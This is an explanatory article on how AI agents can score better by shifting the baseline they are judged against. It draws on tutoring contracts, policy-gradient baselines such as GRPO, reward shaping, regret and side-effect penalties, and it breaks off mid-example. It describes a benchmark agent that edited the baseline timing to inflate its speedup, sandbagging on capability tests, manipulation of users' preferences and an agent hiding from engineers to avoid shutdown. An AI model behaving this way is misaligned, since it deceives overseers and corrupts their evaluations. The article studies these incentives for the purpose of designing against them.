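# Agents that influence the baselines they are judged against

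## What does it mean for an agent to shift the reference point it is judged against?

Many scores in artificial intelligence are comparisons. A developer who wants to know whether an AI system has made a program faster divides the old running time by the new one. A designer who wants a cleaning robot to leave a room undisturbed compares the room with the state it would be in if the robot had stayed still. The value, state or record used for comparison is the reference point, and researchers usually call it a baseline when it is part of a particular method. If an AI system can influence its reference point, its score can rise without its work improving.

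### Agents, rewards and comparisons

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns to make a series of decisions from rewards. As Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment, which is the world outside it. The state is the condition of that world at a given moment, an action is what the agent does next, and the reward is a number that rates the action in that state. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The agent's goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

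$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything that chance decides.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. It depends only on the current grid, not on how the grid looked earlier or how it would look if the agent had acted differently.

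Some tasks can only be judged by comparison. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that rewrite machine-learning code, points out that calling a change to an algorithm an improvement requires something to compare it with. Claims of harmlessness also need a comparison. According to *Low impact agency* (2023), to claim that an event had little impact, one has to compare the world with one where the event did not happen. That second world is a counterfactual, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or not at all.

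The general form is simple. Write $Y(\pi)$ for the result under policy $\pi$ and $B$ for the reference point, so that the score is $Y(\pi) - B$. If $B$ is the same whatever the agent does, subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount, and the policy with the best score is also the one with the best result. If $B$ depends on the policy too, the difference in score between two policies becomes

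$$S(\pi_1) - S(\pi_2) = [Y(\pi_1) - Y(\pi_2)] - [B(\pi_1) - B(\pi_2)].$$

The designer meant to reward better results, but the agent is also rewarded for shifting the reference point, and the score alone doesn't show how much came from each. Scores based on ratios have the same weakness. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 5 is twice as fast, but it will look four times as fast if someone records the old time as 20. If the score penalizes distance from a baseline, the agent can reduce the penalty either by changing the world to fit the baseline or by moving the baseline toward the current state of the world.

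Some reference points are defined so that the agent cannot affect them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge an agent against the value that the world would attain if nobody deployed the agent at all. They calculate this value from a separate set of rules for how the world changes without the agent, so it does not depend on the agent's actions. In practice, however, somebody has to estimate the value or run the comparison, and the agent may be able to influence that step. *AI4AI-Bench* runs the original code and the agent's version under the same procedure, on the same hardware and with the same evaluator, so that only the source code differs.

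### A tutor paid for the gain

American school districts already pay some vendors according to how far pupils progress. KQED's *Denver Public Schools pledged to pay tutoring vendors based on their results* describes a contract for online mathematics tutoring in 2022-23. The company received $720 per pupil and could earn up to $940 more by meeting four targets, each of which compared a test or survey before tutoring with one after it. Such contracts now cover AI products as well, among them a reading tutor discussed in FutureEd's *What Happens When Tutoring and EdTech Vendors' Pay Depends on Student Results?*

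Suppose a school pays an AI tutoring system according to how much pupils' scores rise between a first and a last test, and lets the system run both tests. Pupils score 60 on the first test and 80 on the last, a gain of 20 points. If the system had made the first test harder, the same pupils might have scored 40 on it and still scored 80 on the last. The measured gain would have doubled to 40 points, even though the pupils had learned no more.

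In the terms above, the tutoring system is the agent, and setting the questions is one of its actions. The state includes what the pupils know and which scores are on file. The reward is the last score minus the first. Both policies end with a score of 80, so the harder test's whole advantage comes from lowering the reference point from 60 to 40: $(80 - 80) - (40 - 60) = 20$.

A school could instead pay for the final score, and a contract in Duval County, Florida, paid for both growth and final scores. According to FutureEd's *Outcomes-based Tutoring Contracts Get Results, Save Money*, the vendor earned a base fee of $800 per pupil, up to $1,230 for growth, and $420 if the pupil reached proficiency on the state test. A low starting score doesn't help the vendor earn the $420. But the vendor also earns it for a pupil who would have passed without any tutoring. Measuring growth is meant to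 avoid such payments.

### Three routes to the reference point

The tutoring system could have got its 40-point gain in several ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about another.

An agent could shift its baseline by changing the thing being measured. If a tutoring system fills the weeks before the first test with games, pupils will know less on the day than they would have after lessons. A fair and honestly marked test will then correctly give them low scores.

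The system could change the record of what the pupils know without changing what they know, by marking their answers too strictly or entering 40 where they earned 60. This has already happened in software. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent asked to speed up a program got most of its reported speedup by editing the benchmark, including the baseline timing.

The agent could also change which reference point the comparison uses, or when it is measured. It might pick the hardest of several approved tests, or hold the test on the first morning after the summer holiday. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a framework for measuring how well AI agents tune the software that runs language models, shows how much the choice of baseline can change the measured speedup. The same code is 10.6 times faster than the naive file that the work started from and 2.03 times faster than an honest baseline, and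 both figures are accurate. The harder test in the tutoring example also belongs under this route, since 40 is a correct score on that test, though one could equally call it a distorted record of what the pupils know.

Teachers in England have been in roughly the tutor's position. In 2014 the government planned to judge primary schools by pupils' progress between an assessment at age four or five and the end of primary school. Schools would choose and carry out the first assessment themselves. In *Reception baseline research*, Lynch, Bamforth and Sims (2015) asked school staff what they expected to change. They found that 27% of schools would definitely hold the first assessment earlier in the term than before, and another 29% might. They also found that 6% would definitely change what the class did before the assessment, and 17% might. Few expected to give pupils less help during the assessment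 or to mark more cautiously. One teacher thought people might look for the hardest approved test, and said they would certainly do so themselves.

These were forecasts from staff who had not yet seen the approved tests. The figure on timing is also ambiguous. Lynch and colleagues read it as a sign of possible gaming, because an earlier test leaves more room for progress. But a test in the first week arguably shows where children start more accurately than one in the seventh week, when the school has already taught them something. Moving a reference point can make it more accurate, but schools that move it then look better than schools that don't.

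The Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015) reports a randomised trial in 153 schools that all gave the same assessment. Researchers told one group of schools that the results would count towards holding schools to account, and the other that the results would only inform teaching. Pupils in the accountability group scored 61.8 on average, against 64.5 in the other, a gap of 2.7 marks or 4.2%. The gap is in the direction one would expect if some schools were keeping scores low. However, it could be chance, because the margin of error was 3.5 marks either way once the analysts allowed for similarities between pupils in the same school.

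The researchers also had 250 of the pupils independently retested, but by then both groups had improved by 12 or 13 marks, so the retest could not repeat the first measurement.

Shifting the reference point also differs from falsifying the final result. Suppose the tutoring system leaks the answers to the last test, and pupils who deserve 80 score 100. The measured gain is again 40. The school can detect this by testing the pupils a week later with new questions, because the score will fall back to about 80. If the system has lowered the first score instead, the retest will match the final score of 80 and won't reveal the manipulation.

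This distinction is separate from another that is common in the literature. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function (altering the rule that computes the score) from tampering with its input (altering the information the rule receives). They set aside "gaming", where an agent finds an unintended way to score well without altering either. Influence over a reference point can be any of these. A tutor that rewrites the payment formula to subtract a smaller number tampers with the function, and one that enters false first scores tampers with the input. A tutor that teaches nothing until the first test is over only games the scheme, so securing the formula and the files will not stop it.

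### Incentive without intention

Nothing in the example depends on the tutoring system wanting to deceive anybody. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, draw the line this way: an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward that the system receives in training. Intent requires more, namely that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Where an agent can raise its score by influencing a particular variable, it has a control incentive over that variable. The tutoring system has one over the first test, whether or not it contains anything like a plan. (Whether the incentive changes what an agent does depends on further conditions, such as how it learns.)

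Training can lead an agent to shift its baseline even if the agent never plans to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies a procedure that trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Suppose fifty versions of the tutoring system are trained this way, and a few happen to open with difficult questions. Their pupils show larger gains, so the procedure copies them, and after enough rounds most versions open with difficult questions. No version needs a model of why this raises its score. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence often precedes comprehension".

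Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually does. A system can therefore behave well for years while the incentive is present but not revealed, until someone changes the training method. In their experiments, adding the copying procedure to a learner that had behaved as intended could change its behaviour completely, although the performance measure stayed the same.

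Intent still matters for prediction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it would help to distinguish systems that reliably act on their incentives from those that show the behaviour by accident. They add that discussing a system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

Ordinary use of a programme can spoil the reference point it is judged against, even when nobody is trying to influence the result. FutureEd reports that researchers evaluating ten tutoring and software programmes in American schools planned to compare pupils just below an eligibility cutoff, who received the programme, with similar pupils just above it, who did not. This worked for only four of the ten. Much of the comparison group was lost because some schools had given empty places to higher-achieving pupils, and one district had let every first-grader with less than a perfect score on an earlier assessment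 use the reading software.

Influence is not always a fault, either. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If the warning works, the driver brakes and the prediction turns out false, which is the intended result.

### Where the problem arises

Side effects are changes an agent causes that its task did not call for. Penalties for side effects measure how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the world in which the agent did nothing. An agent can keep the penalty low by holding the world near that baseline, even if this means stopping changes that people would otherwise have made.

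When a recommender or chatbot is judged by user satisfaction, the reference point is the user's preferences, and the system is scored by how well its output fits them. Since the output can also change those preferences, the system may score better by making its users easier to please.

A capability snapshot records what a model can do at a set time, for developers or regulators to use in later decisions and comparisons. If the model performs below its ability when tested, everyone who relies on the snapshot starts from a figure that is too low. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

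Before-and-after comparisons score an agent by how much it improves something that already exists, such as how much faster it makes a program run. The agent often needs access to the old version to do the job, and the same access may let it slow that version down, edit its timing or choose a worse version to compare against.

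## When does influence over a reference point change what an agent does?

An agent gains from moving its reference point only if the move changes how its possible actions compare with one another.

The score of a single action $a$ is $S(a) = Y(a) - B$, where $Y(a)$ is the action's result and $B$ is the baseline. As the previous section showed, a $B$ that is the same for every action cancels out when comparing two scores, so the action with the best score also has the best result. $B$ can be wrong, unknown or random, as long as its average does not depend on the action. We call this requirement the independence condition.

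If $B$ depends on the action, a point taken off $B$ is worth as much to the agent as a point added to $Y$. The agent will therefore accept a lower $Y$ whenever $B$ falls by more than $Y$ does. Suppose the tutoring system from the previous section spends lesson time on making the first test harder. The first score falls from 60 to 40, and the last falls from 80 to 75. The measured gain rises from 20 to 35, although the pupils end up knowing less.

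The damage can't exceed the agent's influence. Let $a^*$ be the action with the best result and $\hat a$ the action with the best score. Since $S(\hat a) \geq S(a^*)$,

$$Y(a^*) - Y(\hat a) \leq B(a^*) - B(\hat a).$$

If the tutor can shift the first score by at most 2 points, trying to maximize the measured improvement will never lower the pupils' scores on the last test by more than 2 points.

Independence is also stricter than necessary. If $B$ rose by half a point for every point of $Y$, the score would be half of $Y$ plus a constant, and the best action would stay the same.

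### Difference rewards and Groves payments

Designers often subtract a reference point that has no effect on which action is best, because doing so makes learning easier. If twenty agents all receive the team's total result as their reward, each agent's contribution is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other nineteen. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) subtract from each agent's reward the result the team would have had if that agent's action were replaced with a fixed value, such as zero. Researchers call what remains a difference reward. The proof above shows that this is safe, since the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent did, and the agent can therefore raise its reward only by raising the team's result.

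In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari tested both kinds of reward on a packing problem. Each of twenty agents chose a bin for one item, and the team had to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents given the difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, while agents given the team's total used 7.8. Both rewards favour the same actions, so the gap comes from how easily the agents could learn from each one.

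The condition is easy to break when agents react to one another. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, pack boxes. If A keeps out of the way, it packs 3 boxes and B packs 7. If A blocks the aisle, each packs 4. A designer who computes A's difference reward by deleting A's boxes from the record gets $10 - 7 = 3$ when A keeps out of the way and $8 - 4 = 4$ when it blocks the aisle. A gets a higher reward for blocking the aisle because B's lower output lowers the reference point.

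Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to hold constant everything that the agent's action affects, including other agents' responses, which they call the effect set. Here it would include B's boxes, so the subtracted term would be zero in both cases and A's reward would be 10 or 8. In practice someone has to estimate the effect set. In their experiments on routing network data, Wolpert and Tumer ignored any effect that passed through the other routers' learning or their observations of the network, and called the resulting estimate "rather poor". Even so, costs per packet were up to 32% higher under the conventional shortest-path method than under theirs. A rough reference point can evidently be good enough, at least in a simulation where nothing is searching hard for its flaws.

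Groves payments, from the economics of collective decisions, rely on the same condition. Suppose a town asks residents how much they value each of several projects and builds the one with the highest total. Under a Groves scheme, each resident receives the value that the others reported for the chosen project, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. A resident's benefit and payment then add up to the town's total value minus something the resident cannot influence, so they do best by reporting honestly. Sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid are a special case. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do.

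Wolpert and colleagues describe the Groves mechanism as rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution. Their second experiment, which simulated people choosing music formats, compared a reference point of this kind, where the person chooses no format, with one where the person chooses every format. Both satisfy the independence condition, but the Groves version did much worse. A reference point that meets the condition doesn't change which action is best, but an agent may still fail to find that action.

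### Baselines inside training

Reinforcement learning for language models applies the same subtraction at every update. A model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and training shifts $\theta$ so that answers with high rewards become more likely. The classic method, REINFORCE, moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

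where $R$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in parameters that would make the answer more likely. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out why the baseline drops out on average, provided that it is independent of the answer once the question is known. For a fixed $b$,

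$$\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities add up to one, so a push that is equally strong for every answer cancels out. Subtracting a baseline still helps because it reduces the noise in an average over a few samples. If every reward lies between 100 and 101, an update without a baseline pushes hard towards whichever answers were sampled.

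*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the model's own answers. Earlier practice was to train a second model, typically of comparable size, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments) and compares each with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

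Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, which measures their spread. For example, four answers to a mathematics problem might each get a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of $+1$ and the wrong ones $-1$. If only one is correct, it gets $+1.73$ and the others get $-0.58$ each.

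Now suppose all four are correct. The mean is 1, every difference from it is zero, and so is the standard deviation. The formula has become zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations in setting the advantage to zero. Four wrong answers give the same outcome. The rewards teach the model nothing in either case, although one group is perfect and the other is worthless. (GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and in these groups that penalty is all that remains.)

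This becomes a practical problem as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the number of questions with only correct answers keeps increasing during training, so fewer questions in each batch contribute to training. It discards questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong and samples more until the batch is full. *CoRPO* (2025) points out a related limitation, which is that GRPO compares answers with others in their group and not with an absolute standard of correctness. When answers can earn partial credit, GRPO reinforces an answer that scores 0.3 in a group that averages 0.2, even if a score of 0.3 means the answer is wrong.

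Training doesn't encourage the model to give bad answers on purpose, even though the model produces the whole group and a lower mean raises the advantages of the good answers. The lone correct answer above got 1.73, while each of two correct answers got 1. But the advantages in a group always sum to zero, and the bad answers get the negative ones, so the update makes bad answers less likely. Training pushes the model towards higher expected reward, and lowering the group's average doesn't increase that. By contrast, a worker whose good month raises next month's target may hold back (the ratchet effect).

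One small dependence remains, because each answer's reward is part of the mean it is compared with. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, likens it to being "graded on a curve that includes your own score". With four answers, raising one reward by 1 raises the mean by 1/4, so the answer's advantage rises by only 3/4 before division by the standard deviation. If each answer were compared with the average of the other three, its advantage would rise by the full 1. Han and Hu show that with $G$ answers the two versions differ by the factor $(G-1)/G$. This factor is the same for every answer, so including the answer's own reward acts like a slightly smaller learning step. The reference point depends on the action here, but this does no harm. *Le Critique* (2026) notes that independence is sufficient but not necessary for an unbiased update.

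*ViRA* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases the estimate, because the standard deviation also depends on the answer. The division gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The argument also assumes that the model produces its answers independently, which is why Han and Hu allow an answer's baseline to depend on the other answers in the group. Suppose instead that four attempts at a programming task run on one machine, and one attempt fills the disk so that the other three crash. If all four would otherwise have succeeded, the sabotage raises that attempt's advantage over the other three from 0 to 1, so training would reinforce the sabotage.

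*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) provides some evidence that a fixed shift makes little difference. It replaced the group mean with a constant baseline of either 0, so that only correct answers produce an update, or 1, so that only wrong answers do. Both versions got about as many questions right on the first attempt as standard GRPO, as the theory predicts for large batches. However, an earlier experiment by other researchers found that learning from wrong answers alone worked better, so the result isn't settled.

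Engineering details may explain some of the disagreement. In large training systems, the copy of the model that writes the answers often differs slightly from the copy being trained. Engineers correct for this by reweighting the answers, and usually cap the weights to prevent extreme values. Han and Hu show that with capped weights the cancellation fails, so adding the same constant to every reward can change the update. The experiment with constant baselines used answers from the current model for training, which mostly avoids this problem.

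Teams of agents can use a similar baseline. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the value of an agent's action with the average value of all its possible actions, weighted by its own policy. This avoids having to choose a default action, but it makes the reference point depend on the policy. Earlier researchers who used such an average directly as a reward had found that each change in the policy changed the reward, which then changed the policy again. The paper prevents this by using the average only as a baseline in the policy update, where its expected contribution is zero.

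The distinction matters when an agent collects difference rewards over many steps. The agent's current action does not affect what the default action would achieve at that step, but its earlier actions do, because they helped produce the current state. The agent can therefore increase its total reward by steering into situations where the default would do badly. Some stepwise baselines for side effects have the same weakness.

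### Rewards for progress

A designer may want to reward an agent for getting closer to a distant goal, so that it doesn't have to find the goal by chance. Each step's reference point is then the level the agent had reached one step before, which the agent controls completely. Such a reward breaks the independence condition as stated above, but one version of it is still safe.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified that version. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, add the extra reward

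$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. This is potential-based shaping. The extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the final state also approaches zero as the run gets longer. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. For any given starting state, shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, and the independence condition holds over the whole run even though it fails at each step. Without discounting, the guarantee needs an extra assumption,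 such as every run finishing in the same end state.

Suppose an agent at level 5 drops to level 2 and climbs back, with no discounting and with the level as the potential. Under potential-based shaping, it receives -3 on the way down and +3 on the way up, for a total of zero. If the designer instead rewards gains and ignores losses, the agent receives 0 for the drop and 3 for the climb, so it gains 3 on every loop while ending where it began. Dropping to level 2 lowers the reference point for the next climb, and only the potential-based reward penalizes the drop.

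Discounting doesn't make the loop attractive. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent receives $0.9 \times 2 - 5 = -3.2$ for dropping from level 5 to level 2, then $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ for climbing back. The second reward comes a step later, so it is worth $0.9 \times 2.5 = 2.25$. The total is $-0.95$, the same as the agent would get by staying at level 5 for two steps.

In the historical case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the account of the first experiments from their paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50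 metres. It collected rewards on the part of each circle where it approached the goal, and received no punishment on the rest.

Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a line of states. Every move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one move back give a total of $2 - 1 = 1$, so an agent with unlimited time does better by going back and forth than by finishing. If each move back also carries an extra penalty of 3, the total is $-2$, and reaching the goal is the best plan again.

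Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead an agent to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A reward that counts only gains may work well where levels cannot fall, but it has no general guarantee.

Even the potential-based form guards against manipulation only after scoring begins. Without discounting, and if runs can end at different levels, an agent earns $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, its final level minus its first. A tutor that fills the weeks before the first test with games lowers $\Phi(s_0)$ before losses are penalized, so it earns more for the same final level.

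### Regret, and a history the learner made

Shaping deals with a reference point that the agent's past actions have moved. The same problem appears in online learning, the study of algorithms that repeatedly make a decision and then observe the resulting loss. Researchers usually judge these algorithms by their regret, which is roughly their total loss minus the total they would have had by always taking the best single action.

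Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition goes wrong when the environment reacts to the learner. Let $X_t$ be the learner's action in round $t$ and $f_t$ the loss in that round, a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on all the actions so far. Over $T$ rounds, ordinary regret is

$$\max_y\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, X_t) - f_t(X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}, y)\right].$$

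The second term gives the alternative $y$ the learner's own history. It measures what $y$ would have cost in each round if the learner had switched to it for that round alone. Policy regret gives the alternative a history of its own:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1, \dots, X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y).$$

The two definitions agree if losses depend only on the current action, but can disagree badly otherwise. Suppose a workshop can oil its machine each morning, at a loss of 0.2, or skip it and lose nothing that day. The machine breaks down on any day after a skipped oiling, and the workshop then loses 1 whatever it does. The machine starts in good order and the trial lasts ten days.

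| Policy | Total loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never oil | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Oil every day | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A workshop that never oils has nine breakdowns but no ordinary regret. On each of those days the machine was already broken, so oiling it that morning would not have helped. A workshop that oils daily has an ordinary regret of 2, since it could have saved 0.2 by skipping the oiling on each of the ten days. Ordinary regret therefore ranks the worse policy first. Policy regret compares the nine breakdowns with the ten days of oiling that would have prevented them.

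Arora and colleagues describe how an algorithm could exploit this. It could look for an action that gives every option a high loss in the next round and then keep repeating it, so that its alternatives would always do as badly as it does. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Their definition of policy regret removes this incentive by restoring the independence condition. The second term in policy regret does not depend on what the learner does, so the learner can reduce it only by reducing its own loss.

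*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The workshop is a counterexample, because daily oiling has no policy regret but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 every day of the trial.

Policy regret is harder to keep low, however, because the learner never sees the history that another policy would have produced. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. Any learner has some action $y$ that it chooses in the first round with probability $p > 0$. The environment can set the loss to 0 in the first round, and in every later round to 1 if the first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then $p(T-1)$, while always playing some other action would have given a loss of 0. With $p = 0.5$ and 1,001 rounds, the policy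 regret is 500. Ordinary regret is zero because the current action never affects the current loss.

A learner can do better if the environment forgets. Suppose the loss depends only on the current action and the previous $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary algorithm and make it repeat each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ larger than $m$, before showing it the average loss for the block. Only the first $m$ rounds of a block can still reflect earlier choices. In the rest, the environment is responding to the repeated action alone, so the learner sees roughly what that action would have cost as a permanent policy. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the new one's policy regret is at most

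$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Longer blocks reduce the middle term, the loss from leftover influence, but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a choice among a fixed number of actions, the best balance gives blocks of about $T^{1/3}$ rounds and a policy regret that grows as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that means blocks of 100 rounds and a total policy regret of about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. An ordinary regret bound for the same problem grows as $T^{1/2}$, which would be about 1,000. The learner does not need to know $m$ exactly, but the guarantee weakens as $m$ grows and does not cover an environment where the effects of past actions never fade. In the workshop $m$ is 1, so even two-day blocks would reveal the loss from skipping the oil.

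## Which baseline should a penalty for side effects use?

A robot fetching a box should not break the vases it passes, but its designer cannot list everything it should leave alone. Researchers have therefore tried penalizing change in general and relying on the task reward to outweigh the penalty where the task requires some change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

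$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from it, and $\beta$ is the weight on that distance. With a suitable $\beta$, an agent making an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but an agent crossing a room will walk round a vase, because the detour reduces its reward by less than the penalty for breaking the vase.

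If a baseline meets the independence condition, subtracting it from an agent's score doesn't change which action scores best. But the baseline does affect a penalty based on the distance between it and the state of the world, so such a penalty can still reward the agent for moving the world towards the baseline.

### Two ways to measure change

One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Let the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ be

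$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor up to 1. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. A designer could use $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$ as the penalty, but it hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After breaking one vase, the agent could break ninety-nine more at no extra cost.

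Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which averages the loss over the $K$ states $y$ that the world could be in:

$$d_{\text{reach}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\big).$$

Suppose a room contains two vases, nothing else in it can change, and $\gamma_r = 1$. The room has four possible states, all reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of $2/4 = 0.5$, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of $3/4 = 0.75$. The simpler measure would give a penalty of 1 in either case.

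Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. Their method is attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies $M$ auxiliary reward functions, $R_1$ to $R_M$, and $V_i(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from state $s$ if $R_i$ were its goal. The distance is the average change in these values:

$$d_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \big|V_i(s_t) - V_i(s'_t)\big|.$$

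A robot that spills paint on a factory floor becomes worse at every goal that needs a clean floor, so the penalty rises even if the designer never mentioned paint. The auxiliary functions do not have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found five were enough to prevent side effects in their small test worlds.

Relative reachability penalizes only losses in what the agent can do, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. If the agent expects engineers to switch it off, hiding from them would increase what it can do, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize it for hiding.

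### The starting state and the sushi belt

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. The agent cannot alter this baseline afterwards, and the baseline works well where nothing else changes. In most environments other things do change, so the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, even the movement of a clock's hands.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind illustrate the problem with a small grid containing a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it disturbs the sushi. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish, so it is penalized if the baseline is the starting state. It can avoid this penalty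 by knocking the dish off the belt, which is an example of interference, meaning stopping changes that others would have made.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so the agent has no reason to do anything but follow a default policy, such as staying still. If another policy earns more than the default, the penalty creates an incentive to interfere.

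Their simplest example is a world that moves from an old state to a new one if left alone, and can never go back. The agent can prevent the move, and earns a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Let $F_{\text{old}}$ and $F_{\text{new}}$ be the chances that the next task requires the old or the new state. The agent does better by preventing the move whenever

$$F_{\text{old}} > (1 - \gamma)\, F_{\text{new}}.$$

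With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows the change only if tasks that need the new state are at least a hundred times as likely as tasks that need the old one.

### Doing nothing from the start

The inaction baseline replaces the starting state with the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the idea to Armstrong and Levinstein, who in 2017 compared the world with one where nobody had ever deployed the agent. Later papers usually imagine an agent that is present but idle, which can give a different baseline because the mere presence of a machine may change how people behave.

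The agent cannot influence this baseline either, but it can still move the world back towards it. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for removing it. The episode lasts 20 steps.

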